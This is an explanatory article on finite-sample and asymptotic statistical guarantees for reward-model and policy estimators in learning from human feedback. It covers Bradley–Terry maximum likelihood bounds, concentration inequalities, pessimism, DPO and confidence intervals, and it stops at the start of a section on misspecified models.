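# Finite-sample and asymptotic guarantees for estimators in learning from human feedback

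## What does a statistical guarantee about learning from human feedback promise?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, usually a large language model, on people's judgments of its outputs. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a statistical model fitted to those comparisons gives answers numerical scores, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to produce higher-scoring answers. Human judgments are expensive, so developers never have as many as they would like, and everything they compute from those judgments is an estimate with some error.

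A statistical guarantee is a theorem that limits this error. A finite-sample (or non-asymptotic) guarantee bounds the error at the actual sample size, except with a small stated probability. An asymptotic guarantee describes the error in the limit as the sample grows, and people use this limit as an approximation at their actual sample size. A claim such as "this model gives a harmful answer to fewer than one prompt in a thousand" usually relies on one of these two kinds of guarantee.

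### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged the answers of 21 language models. One prompt is the question of who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma; another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that this might have changed. The participant preferred the second answer. This data point consists of a prompt x, two answers, and a single bit recording the preference.

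To get from such bits to a score, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference in reward:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The S-shaped curve σ is the logistic function. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves them unchanged, and no amount of comparison data can determine the absolute level of the rewards.

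The reward function still needs a form with finitely many unknowns. The standard choice in theory is a linear one, r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y). Here φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers ("features") that a language model computes internally for the prompt and answer, and θ is a list of d weights to estimate. The dimension d is large: Liu and colleagues give 768 for the small version of GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) is the θ under which the observed judgments are most probable, that is, the θ that maximises

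Σᵢ log σ(θᵀ[φ(winner i) − φ(loser i)]).

This is logistic regression on feature differences. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat the feature map φ as known and fixed, but they point out that reward learning could also change φ in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback. Theorems about θ therefore cover only the last layer of a network whose other layers usually change too in practice.

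With a fitted reward r̂ in hand, the developer improves the policy, which is the field's name for the language model seen as a rule π that assigns probabilities to answers. The aim is to raise the expected reward while staying near the model one started from:

J(w) = E[r̂(x, y)] − τ · KL(π_w ‖ π_ref).

Here w stands for the model's weights, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ), π_ref is the starting model, and τ sets the price of drifting away. The algorithm climbs J by following its gradient, the direction in which a small change of w raises J fastest. Nobody can compute that gradient exactly, because it is an average over every prompt and every possible answer. But the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so the reward part of the gradient is

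E[r̂(x, y) · ∇ log π_w(y given x)],

an average over answers that the model itself generates. The algorithm samples a batch of answers, averages over the batch, takes a small step and starts again. Proximal policy optimisation, long the dominant algorithm, also restricts the size of each step and uses a second estimate, of how much reward to expect, to reduce the noise. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and fits the policy straight to the comparisons, but it is still maximum likelihood under Bradley–Terry, as Liu and colleagues show.

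A developer estimates the reward parameters θ from comparisons and the gradient from batches of scored answers. After training, the developer checks a sample of the model's answers to estimate its failure rate, the share of prompts on which it misbehaves. An error in θ makes all later training optimize the wrong reward. An error in one gradient makes one training step worse, but later steps may correct it. An error in the failure rate can lead someone to release a model that misbehaves too often.

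### The two kinds of statement

Write θ₀ for the true parameter and θ̂ for the estimate from n comparisons. The two guarantees look like this:

| Kind | Statement |
|---|---|
| Finite-sample | For this n: P(error of θ̂ greater than ε(n, d, δ)) ≤ δ |
| Asymptotic | As n → ∞: √n · (θ̂ − θ₀) tends to a normal distribution N(0, V) |

In the finite-sample statement, δ is the failure probability and ε is a limit on the error, calculated from the sample size n, the dimension d and the δ one can tolerate. In the asymptotic statement, the error is multiplied by √n because it would otherwise shrink to zero; the scaled error tends to a normal distribution with covariance matrix V. In practice, one treats this limit as exact at the actual sample size and takes the estimate plus or minus about 1.96 of its standard deviations as a 95% interval. For preference data, Zhu and colleagues prove both a finite-sample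 bound on the error of the MLE, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ at the given n and d, and an asymptotic theorem that √n times the error tends to a normal distribution.

The asymptotic statement does not specify how large n must be. *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT* (2012) quotes the statistician Le Cam's 1986 remark that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n". A sequence can take any values for its first million terms and still converge. The normal approximation is often excellent, but the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as simulation.

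The limit also keeps everything except n fixed. According to Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, early reinforcement learning theory did the same and gave little guidance for very large problems. The same concern applies to reward models. With 4,096 features and, say, 20,000 comparisons, there are about five comparisons per parameter, and a theorem that fixes d and lets n grow without bound gives no reason to think five is enough.

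Many finite-sample guarantees, including the bound by Zhu and colleagues, contain a constant C that the theorem leaves unspecified. Such a bound holds at every n and shows how the error scales, but nobody can compute a confidence interval from it. Chen and colleagues concede that results of this type typically suppress constants and logarithmic factors, which can considerably affect the accuracy of a confidence interval.

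A Berry–Esseen bound is a finite-sample guarantee about an asymptotic approximation. It limits how far an estimator's true distribution can be from a normal distribution at a given sample size. Chen and colleagues present one for temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that estimates how much reward a policy will earn. The leading term of their bound shrinks like the sample size to the power −1/3. The bound is informative only when the sample size exceeds a polynomial in the dimension, and the smallest sufficient sample size is an open question.

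### Where the guarantees come from

Most of the results in this field grow out of four facts about probability.

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, concerns the average p̂ of n independent observations, each between 0 and 1, with true mean p:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

People usually set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve, which shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, the average lies within √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) of the truth. The bound holds because a bounded variable X cannot have heavy tails. The expected value of e^(s(X − p)) is at most e^(s²/8), these factors multiply over independent observations, and Markov's inequality (a positive variable is rarely many times its mean) turns the product into a bound on the probability of a large deviation.

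Bernstein's inequality brings in the variance σ². In the version that Chen and colleagues give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2σ² ln(4/δ) / n) + 2 ln(4/δ) / (3n).

The proof of Bernstein's inequality is the same as Hoeffding's, except that the limit on the exponential average uses the variance σ² as well as the range. Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, a variable equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it is looser than necessary whenever the real spread is smaller. For a model that fails on 1% of prompts and a test of 10,000 prompts, Hoeffding's half-width at δ = 0.05 is 1.36 percentage points, more than the failure rate itself, while Bernstein's is 0.32. Since σ² is normally unknown, an "empirical" Bernstein inequality replaces it with the sample variance, which makes the constants somewhat larger.

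The union bound says that the chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The events need not be independent, because any overlap is counted more than once and can only make the sum too large. The union bound is used to make many bounds hold at once. To control 1,000 rates together with total failure probability 0.05, one gives each rate a δ of 0.00005. Hoeffding's half-width depends on δ only through a logarithm, so with 100 observations per rate it grows only from 0.136 to 0.230.

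The asymptotic guarantees come from the central limit theorem. For independent observations from one distribution with finite variance, √n(p̂ − p)/σ tends to the standard normal distribution as n grows. This happens because the effects of skewness and finer features on the distribution of the rescaled sum vanish, leaving only those of the mean and variance. The result extends to the MLE because, for large n, its error is approximately a linear function of an average over the n comparisons.

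### Sixty wins in a hundred

Suppose 100 annotators, drawn independently from some population, each compare answer A with answer B, and 60 prefer A. The unknown p is the share of the population that would prefer A. The 95% confidence interval for p has a half-width of √(ln 40 / 200) ≈ 0.136 under Hoeffding's inequality and 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.096 under the normal approximation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each interval for p can be converted into one for the difference in reward between A and B, whose maximum likelihood estimate is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The last column gives the exact binomial probability that each method's interval misses p when the population is evenly split.

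| Method | Half-width | Interval for p | Interval for reward difference | Chance of missing if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.136 | 0.464 to 0.736 | −0.14 to 1.02 | 0.7% |
| Normal approximation | 0.096 | 0.504 to 0.696 | 0.02 to 0.83 | 5.7% |

A developer most likely wants to know whether people prefer A at all, and the methods lead to different answers. The normal interval narrowly excludes an even split, while Hoeffding's interval includes it.

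The wider interval, from Hoeffding's inequality, has at most a 5% chance of missing the true value for every n and every p, without requiring a judgment about whether 100 is large enough. The normal interval misses slightly more than 5% of the time in this example, and can miss far more often when failures are rare. Hoeffding's inequality needs about 200 comparisons to reach the half-width that the normal approximation gives with 100, and its interval is wider than necessary here, since its actual chance of missing is far below 5%. Bernstein's inequality doesn't help when the split is nearly even. With the variance set at 0.24, its half-width is 0.174, the widest of all. Both intervals in the table assume that the annotators are independent. If ten people had supplied ten judgments each, both calculations would need to change.

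### What 1 − δ refers to

For both kinds of guarantee, the probability in P(error > ε) ≤ δ is over repeated draws of the data, with the true value held fixed. Before the annotators answer, a 95% interval is random and has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value. Once the interval has been computed, its endpoints are fixed and it either contains the true value or does not, so 95% is not the probability that the true value lies inside it. Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, considered whether the probability could be attached to an interval already computed and wrote that the answer is "obviously in the negative".

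*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the gap between a procedure's guarantee and a single result with a deliberately silly example. The procedure takes two independent observations of a continuous quantity. If the first is larger, it reports the interval from minus infinity to infinity; otherwise it reports an empty interval. This is a valid 50% confidence procedure for the mean. Yet anyone who sees the output knows for certain whether it contains the mean, so the 50% figure doesn't describe that particular interval.

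This difference matters for safety tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers test 1,000 models, 900 of which have a failure rate over the limit. The test is designed so that such a model passes at most 5% of the time. If it passes 5% of the 900 unsafe models and 80 of the 100 safe ones, 125 models pass, and 45 of them (36%) are unsafe. The test has still met its guarantee. To turn δ into a probability that a particular model is unsafe, developers also need to know how common unsafe models were before testing, which concentration inequalities and limit theorems don't provide.

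Neyman held that a confidence interval allows us to act as if the true value were inside it, under a rule that errs at a known rate in the long run. This suits a developer who makes many release decisions by one fixed rule better than someone worried about a single model. Few readers of a safety report will keep in mind the difference between the rule's long-run error rate and the probability that a particular interval contains the true value. According to *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, statistics professors around the world try to teach this distinction and largely fail. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings of statistical results in every group, from students to professional researchers and teachers of methodology.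 One common error was to read a confidence interval as a probability statement about the true value.

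## How accurately can a reward model be learned from a given number of comparisons?

Most later bounds for preference data extend, or complain about, one that Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023. It concerns linear rewards under the Bradley–Terry model. Write xᵢ for the feature difference in comparison i (the features of one answer minus those of the other), L for an upper limit on the length of any answer's feature vector, and B for the signal strength, the length of the true parameter θ₀ or a known upper limit on it. The MLE θ̂ searches only among vectors of length at most B. The comparisons enter the bound through the data covariance S = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ. For every λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

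‖θ̂ − θ₀‖_(S+λI) ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (κ²n) + λB²).

The subscript denotes a weighted length, ‖v‖_M = √(vᵀMv). With λ = 0, the square of the left-hand side is the average of [(θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀxᵢ]² over the data, which is the mean squared error in the reward differences of the pairs that annotators saw. An unweighted bound isn't available in general. For example, if the two answers in every pair had the same length, changing the weight on length wouldn't change the likelihood, so no number of such comparisons could determine that weight. The term λI adds a little weight in every direction, and the λB² term in the bound accounts for this addition. When the comparisons cover every direction, λ can be zero. Otherwise, setting λ = (d + log(1/δ)) / (B²κ²n) makes the two terms equal.

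The minimum slope κ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest reward difference that the model allows. It measures how much information the least informative possible comparison gives about the reward difference. If one answer's reward is higher by 6, annotators prefer it 99.8% of the time, and a few hundred such judgments are hardly enough to distinguish a difference of 6 from one of 8.

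### Where d + log(1/δ) comes from

The proof shows that a parameter far from θ₀ would fit the data noticeably worse. Let ℓ(θ) be the average negative log-likelihood, which the MLE minimises, and let Δ = θ̂ − θ₀. The second derivative of ℓ is (1/n) Σᵢ σ′(θᵀxᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ. The slope σ′ never falls below κ, so ℓ curves by at least κ times S, and a Taylor expansion around θ₀ gives

ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ₀) − ∇ℓ(θ₀)ᵀΔ ≥ (κ/2) · ‖Δ‖²_S.

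(Zhu and colleagues leave out the ½, which only changes C.) Since θ̂ minimises ℓ, we have ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ(θ₀), and therefore (κ/2) · ‖Δ‖²_S ≤ −∇ℓ(θ₀)ᵀΔ. So the error can be large only if the gradient at the true parameter is large.

With unlimited data that gradient would be zero. With n comparisons it equals −(1/n) Σᵢ Vᵢxᵢ, where Vᵢ is the outcome of comparison i (1 or 0) minus its true probability. The Vᵢ are independent, have mean zero and lie between −1 and 1. If X is the matrix with rows xᵢ, the squared length of the gradient, weighted by the inverse of S + λI, is VᵀMV with M = (1/n²) X(S+λI)⁻¹Xᵀ. This matrix has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and none exceeds 1/n. On average, then, the noise is at most d/n, one portion of 1/n for each direction in the data. A tail inequality for such quadratic forms, which Hsu, Kakade and Zhang published in 2012, limits how far the noise can exceed its average.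 With probability at least 1 − δ,

VᵀMV ≤ (d + 2√(d log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ)) / n ≤ 3(d + log(1/δ)) / n.

The dimension and log(1/δ) add rather than multiply because a single inequality covers all directions at once. Earlier bounds for related problems used a union bound, which introduced extra logarithmic factors.

What remains is algebra. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds −∇ℓ(θ₀)ᵀΔ by the length of the gradient times the length of Δ. Two vectors of length at most B are at most 2B apart, so the λI part of the norm adds no more than 2κλB². With every length of Δ now in the norm with subscript S+λI,

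(κ/2) · ‖Δ‖² ≤ √(3(d + log(1/δ)) / n) · ‖Δ‖ + 2κλB².

Solving this quadratic inequality for ‖Δ‖ gives the bound.

There is a slip in the published lemma. It prints κ (which the paper calls γ) as 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), the slope at a reward difference of LB. But two feature vectors of length L can point in opposite directions, so their difference can have length 2L and the reward difference can reach 2LB. The paper's own proof uses 2LB, as does its theorem for rankings split into pairs. Because κ shrinks exponentially, the slip is not a detail: at LB = 3 the corrected bound is 18 times as large. (The printed version is right if L limits the feature differences instead.)

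Some researchers take this exponential dependence as a sign that squared error is the wrong measure. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that multiplying a learned reward by ten changes its squared error but not which answer it ranks highest. If people only compare answers, a true numerical reward may not even be a meaningful concept. The paper proposes measuring error in pairwise win rates instead, and predicts that this error will be much smaller than the squared error at realistic sample sizes.

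### An accurate parameter and a bad policy

Developers want a good policy, but a small ‖θ̂ − θ₀‖_S doesn't guarantee one. Zhu and colleagues show this with one prompt and four possible answers. The true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9, and B is 2. The third weight is included only because the paper requires the weights to sum to zero. The data consist of n − 1 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ and a single comparison of a₂ with a₃. The last column gives the approximate estimates for large n if a₂ wins that single comparison.

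| Answer | Features | True reward | Estimate if a₂ beats a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Although a₂ is worse than a₃, it wins with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. When it does, the MLE makes the first weight as large as the limit B allows, since nothing else in the data contradicts it. A greedy policy, which gives the answer with the highest estimated reward, then picks a₁ and loses 1.0 compared with a₄. At large n the expected loss is therefore about 0.27. Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, so more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem.

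The error bound still holds. The first weight is wrong by 2.36, but only one of the n comparisons depends on it, so it adds just 5.6/n to the squared weighted error. At n = 10,000 that is 0.0006. An average over the data can't reveal the problem, but a greedy policy is exposed to it because it picks the action with the highest estimated reward, which is often an overestimate. Zhu and colleagues connect this with overoptimisation in practice, where the true reward rises and then falls as training continues to raise the learned reward.

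Their remedy is pessimism. Take all parameters within the error bound of θ̂, evaluate each policy by the least favourable of them, and choose the policy whose worst case is best. For linear rewards this amounts to subtracting a penalty:

score(π) = θ̂ᵀ(φ_π − v) − f · ‖φ_π − v‖_((S+λI)⁻¹).

Here φ_π is the average feature vector of the policy's answers, f is the right-hand side of the error bound, and v is a reference vector of our choice. With v = 0 in the example, the penalty on a₁ does not shrink as n grows, because f falls as 1/√n while the norm grows as √n along the direction tested only once. The penalty on a₄ falls as 1/√n. The pessimistic policy avoids a₁ and a₂, and with probability at least 1 − δ it loses at most C · log(1/δ)/√n.

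The general guarantee multiplies f by ‖φ_π* − v‖_((S+λI)⁻¹), where π* is the best policy. This factor measures how well the data cover the answers of π*. As long as θ₀ lies within the error bound, no policy's score exceeds its true value, and the chosen policy scores at least as high as π*. The loss is then at most the amount by which the score of π* understates its true value, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how well the data cover bad policies.

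The choice of v can greatly affect the size of the penalty. Suppose there are two answers, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them reveals nothing about the first weight, so with v = 0 the penalty can be arbitrarily large, even though the first weight has no effect on which answer is better. Setting v to one of the two feature vectors avoids this. Zhu and colleagues recommend the most common feature vector in the data.

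They also prove that no method can do much better than pessimism. For d above 6 and n at least of order dΛ², every method loses at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem whose coverage factor is at most Λ. The proof uses problems with d/3 prompts. For each prompt, the learner must decide which of two answers is better, but only a share 2/Λ² of the comparisons involves the answer whose reward is in doubt. The result shows that the dependence on n, d and Λ is right, but not that the factor 1/κ is unavoidable, because the signal strength in these problems is 1.

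### Counting candidate reward functions

Nobody can run this algorithm directly on a neural network, and linear rewards on fixed features are a narrow class. A more general approach takes a list of N candidate reward functions of any form, assumes the true one is on the list, and picks the candidate with the highest likelihood. A candidate that predicts the wrong preference probabilities can have a higher likelihood than the true one only by chance, and the probability of this falls exponentially with the sum of its squared prediction errors. By a union bound over the list, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen candidate's squared errors in reward differences sum to at most a constant times ln(N/δ). The bound on the mean squared error over n comparisons therefore falls as ln(N/δ)/n, and squaring the number of candidates at most doubles it.

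*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) states this result with the constant 2e ≈ 5.4 for rewards between 0 and 1. That constant is too small. A counterexample has 1,000 comparisons between answers of equal true reward, and two candidate rewards: the true one and one that gives the first answer in each pair an advantage of 0.142. With δ = 0.05, the wrong candidate's summed squared error (20.2) is just over the stated limit (20.1), so the MLE should pick it at most 5% of the time. The MLE picks it whenever the first answers win at least 518 comparisons, which happens 13% of the time. The same proof steps give a constant of 8e², about 59. The rate is unaffected, but intervals calculated from the printed constant are too narrow.

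For a model with d parameters stored at 16 bits each, ln N is at most about 11d, so this approach recovers the familiar dependence on d. The reward model for InstructGPT had 6 billion parameters, which puts ln N as high as 67 billion, far more than the number of comparisons in any human dataset. If reward models learn from fewer comparisons than this, something other than the size of the class must explain it.

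### When greedy sampling is enough

RLHF doesn't normally train the greedy policy of the four-answer example, because its objective includes the KL penalty. With a penalty of weight τ, the best policy has a known form:

π(y given x) ∝ π_ref(y given x) · e^(r(x, y)/τ).

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of e^(1/τ). Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, build on this fact. An answer that was rare under the starting model stays fairly rare even if the fitted reward badly overestimates it. The KL term also makes the objective curve around its maximum, so that a small error in the reward causes a loss proportional to its square. They plug the MLE straight into the formula, without any penalty for uncertainty, and prove that the result comes within ε of the best achievable objective once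 n is of order

(1/τ) · e^(2/τ) · K · ln(N/δ) / ε.

K, a data coverage coefficient, is the largest ratio, over all pairs of answers, of the pair's probability under the starting model to its frequency in the data. Halving ε takes twice as many comparisons, compared with four times as many at a 1/√n rate.

This theorem doesn't contradict the four-answer example. No comparison in that example involves a₄, so K is infinite if the starting model ever gives that answer. Wu and colleagues changed the assumption about the data as well as the objective. They require the data to cover every answer the starting model can give, which is natural if developers sample the compared answers from that model.

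The factor e^(2/τ) is a bigger problem. Li and Yan (2025) report in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that the best τ for InstructGPT was around 0.01 to 0.02. At τ = 0.02 the factor is e^100, or about 10^43. The simulations by Wu and colleagues used τ = 1, six fixed answers and a small linear model. In that setting, greedy sampling had only slightly higher cumulative losses than methods that add a bonus for uncertainty. We can infer little from these results about how the methods would compare at τ = 0.02.

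Pessimism can remove the exponential factor. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) summarizes the known results for the usual KL penalty. With pessimism, the sample size grows only polynomially in 1/τ and the data need to cover only the best policy, whereas methods without it need either data that cover every possible policy or a sample size exponential in 1/τ. In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), the loss of the pessimistic method is at most of order ln N/(τn) times a squared coverage factor. A lower bound has the same form with a different coverage factor, and the bound for greedy sampling has an extra e^(1/τ). When a model makes a sequence of decisions, the method without pessimism in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026)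 achieves the 1/ε rate, and adding pessimism removes the explicit exponential dependence on 1/τ and on the number of steps.

These exponential factors, such as e^(1/τ), appear in upper bounds, so they don't prove that greedy sampling needs that much data. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) leaves open whether pessimism is needed at large temperatures (large τ). For now, greedy sampling has a good guarantee when the KL penalty is strong and the data come from the starting model, but its guarantees are too weak to be useful at the weak penalties developers have actually used.

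### Deep networks

A reward model has to score answers from features of their text because it has so few comparisons per answer. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of 130 language models based on more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in one comparison, so M answers yield only M/2 comparisons, while estimating a separate score for each answer takes at least on the order of M log M. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network on top of fixed embeddings (numerical summaries of the text) can still learn the preference probabilities. However, their convergence rate holds only if training gets close to the best possible fit and the sample is sufficiently large, and they don't specify how large.

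Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, give a bound with a stated failure probability. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of q inputs, with s roughly the number of derivatives it has. A larger network can approximate this function better but also fits more noise, and their theorem balances the two with a network whose depth grows roughly as √n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss of the greedy policy is at most of order

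[n^(−s/(q+2s)) + √(log(1/δ)/n)]^(1/(3−2α)),

leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on q. The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how clear people's preferences are. At α = 0 there is no assumption. As α approaches 1, the best answer beats every alternative by a solid margin on nearly all prompts.

Suppose s = 2 and q = 10. In the limit of perfectly clear preferences, halving the bound takes 2⁷ = 128 times as many comparisons. With no assumption about clarity, it takes 2²¹, or about two million, times as many. If q = 768, the number of features in the small GPT-2, even the clear case takes 2³⁸⁶ times as many. The theorem shows that deep reward models can converge, but it doesn't explain why they work with the number of comparisons people have. A plausible explanation is that real rewards depend on far fewer than q dimensions, which the theorem doesn't assume.

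Clear preferences make the best answer easy to identify, because a moderately wrong reward still ranks it first. But large reward differences also reduce the minimum slope, which makes the rewards themselves hard to estimate, and the bound also contains a version of 1/κ. Whether clear preferences help overall depends on whether the developer needs the ranking or the reward values.

In simulations with ten inputs, two possible answers and 16,384 training comparisons, Luo and colleagues found that the loss first fell and then rose as networks grew, and that a wide range of network sizes gave losses close to the minimum. When they replaced the preference probabilities of 10% to 80% of the comparisons with values between 0.4 and 0.6, losses rose with the share replaced. A language model, however, can give far more than two answers to a prompt. The bound grows with the number of possible answers,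 and it requires enough comparisons to connect all of them.

### Reward model or direct preference optimisation?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same data to estimate the policy instead of a reward model. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, construct a task in which this is much less accurate than learning a reward model from the same number of comparisons. The model outputs two tokens (units of text). The reward for the first is linear in d features, of which only k matter, and the reward for the second depends on one feature.

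A reward model can learn the two parts separately. A standard method for sparse problems, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, then finds the k relevant features with an error of at most order √(k log d / n). DPO can't separate the parts, because the right probability for the first token also depends on how much reward the second is likely to add. That extra term can involve all d features, so the vector DPO has to estimate is not sparse, and its error is at least of order d/n. Both methods have the same number of parameters here and could represent the truth exactly.

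These two results show an advantage for the reward model only when comparisons are limited, because the upper bound on its error falls as 1/√n while the lower bound on DPO's error falls as 1/n. Ignoring constants, with d = 4,096 and k = 10 the bounds cross at about 200,000 comparisons. Shi and colleagues also prove an error of order k log d / n for a method that directly restricts the number of nonzero weights. That method beats DPO at every n, but it searches over subsets of features, which is impractical when d is large. The lower bound for DPO establishes that a task exists where DPO does this badly, but it doesn't show that typical tasks are like this.

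Their limited experiment fits the theory. They trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, labelled for overall quality or for safety, and the separate reward model did better than the reward implied by DPO as the number of comparisons fell. If the reward model's class does not contain the true reward but the policy class contains the best policy, DPO can do better, even with unlimited data.

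### A bound one can compute

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a developer can't calculate any of the earlier bounds, because some depend on the complexity of the class of reward functions and others on the true parameter. Zhu and colleagues have a bound for nonlinear rewards, but it contains a term that stays positive however large n becomes, and they left removing it as an open problem.

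For linear rewards and λ = 0, the new bound on ‖θ̂ − θ₀‖_S is

(1/κ) · √((d + 2√(d log(2/δ)) + 2 log(2/δ)) / n).

The bound has no unspecified constant, because the proof follows the steps above but keeps the numbers explicit instead of absorbing them into C. For nonlinear rewards, the feature differences become gradients of the reward with respect to the parameters. The curvature of the reward function adds another term, which Zhu and colleagues had bounded by a constant. Chen and colleagues show that the comparison noise multiplying this curvature largely averages out, so the bound goes to zero as n grows. A second theorem replaces the gradients at the unknown θ₀ with gradients at the learned θ̂, which a developer can calculate.

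This is progress, but mostly for small models. The nonlinear bounds hold only when B is small enough and n exceeds some n* that the theorems don't specify, so the complaint that motivated them still partly applies. They also require the smallest eigenvalue of the data covariance to be positive. Since n comparisons can cover at most n directions, that eigenvalue is always zero when the model has more parameters than there are comparisons, which is the case for every large neural reward model with all its parameters trained.

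The experiment trained an 84-parameter reward model for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, on preferences generated by a known reward function rather than by people. With 100 comparisons and δ = 0.05, even the linear formula with κ at its maximum of 1/4 would allow an error of 4.5 in reward differences, enough to turn a coin flip into a 99% preference. The trained model predicted 73% of preferences correctly.

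The theory was more useful for choosing which samples to collect next. Adding 50 random samples raised accuracy to 77%, while adding 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue, and so to cover the directions where the existing data was least informative, raised it to 96%.

Choosing comparisons by uncertainty can also fail. Li and Yan analyse methods that favour answers whose reward might be high relative to a reference answer. In their example with three answers, such a method keeps comparing the two uncertain answers, which doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how their rewards differ from the reference answer's. With probability at least 16%, the method stays stuck for a number of rounds exponential in the maximum reward divided by τ. Their alternative compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and they prove that its total loss grows only polynomially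 in all the model's parameters. The proof covers a single prompt with a finite list of answers.

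## What do asymptotic analyses say about the same estimators?

The finite-sample bounds are large partly because their proofs allow for the worst case at every step. Asymptotic analysis gives the actual spread of the estimates, but only in the limit as the sample size goes to infinity with the number of parameters fixed.

### The normal limit and the Fisher information

The MLE sits where the gradient of the average loss ℓ is zero. Close to the true parameter that gradient is nearly linear, which gives

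θ̂ − θ₀ ≈ −A⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ₀),

where A is the expected second derivative of the loss. The gradient ∇ℓ(θ₀) is an average over n independent comparisons, so the central limit theorem makes it approximately normal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison with feature difference x and preference probability p = σ(θ₀ᵀx) adds p(1 − p)xxᵀ to the second derivative, and its gradient has exactly the same covariance. The average of this matrix is the Fisher information, I = E[p(1 − p)xxᵀ]. Since A = I, the covariance of the error is I⁻¹ · I · I⁻¹ / n, and

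√n · (θ̂ − θ₀) → N(0, I⁻¹).

Liu and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that a comparison is informative when the two answers have very different features and the outcome is uncertain. A pair whose rewards differ by 6 carries about a hundredth of the information of an evenly matched pair with the same feature difference. Such a pair adds little to the Fisher information, but the mere possibility of one determines the minimum slope κ for the whole dataset in the finite-sample bound.

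Suppose a model has 84 parameters and allows reward differences up to 6, every compared pair has a reward difference of 1, and δ = 0.05. The explicit finite-sample bound of Chen, Chen and colleagues on the root-mean-square error in reward differences is then about 4,560/√n, roughly 200 times the 23.3/√n given by the normal limit. If all possible reward differences were close to zero, the two figures would be 45.0/√n and 20.6/√n. Most of the remaining gap arises because the bound allows for a noise variance of 1 in each yes-or-no judgment, when the variance is never above 1/4. Using 1/4 would reduce the finite-sample figure to 22.5/√n, so κ accounts for nearly all of the 200-fold gap.

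### An interval for a reward difference

Suppose a developer wants to know how much better one answer is than another, and z is the difference between their features. The estimated reward difference is θ̂ᵀz, and its approximate 95% interval is

θ̂ᵀz ± 1.96 · √(zᵀ Î⁻¹ z / n).

Here Î is the Fisher information computed from the data, with the fitted preference probabilities in place of the true ones. The earlier example of 60 wins in 100 comparisons has one parameter and Î = 0.24, so the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.81. Converting the normal interval for the win rate gave 0.02 to 0.83. The same limit theorem justifies both intervals, which differ because the approximation is not exact at n = 100.

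The factor 1.96 is right for a single pair chosen in advance. A developer who wants 128 such intervals to all hold at once needs a factor of about 3.5, by the union bound. With 2,048 features, covering every possible pair of answers at once requires a factor of about 46.

### When the model is wrong

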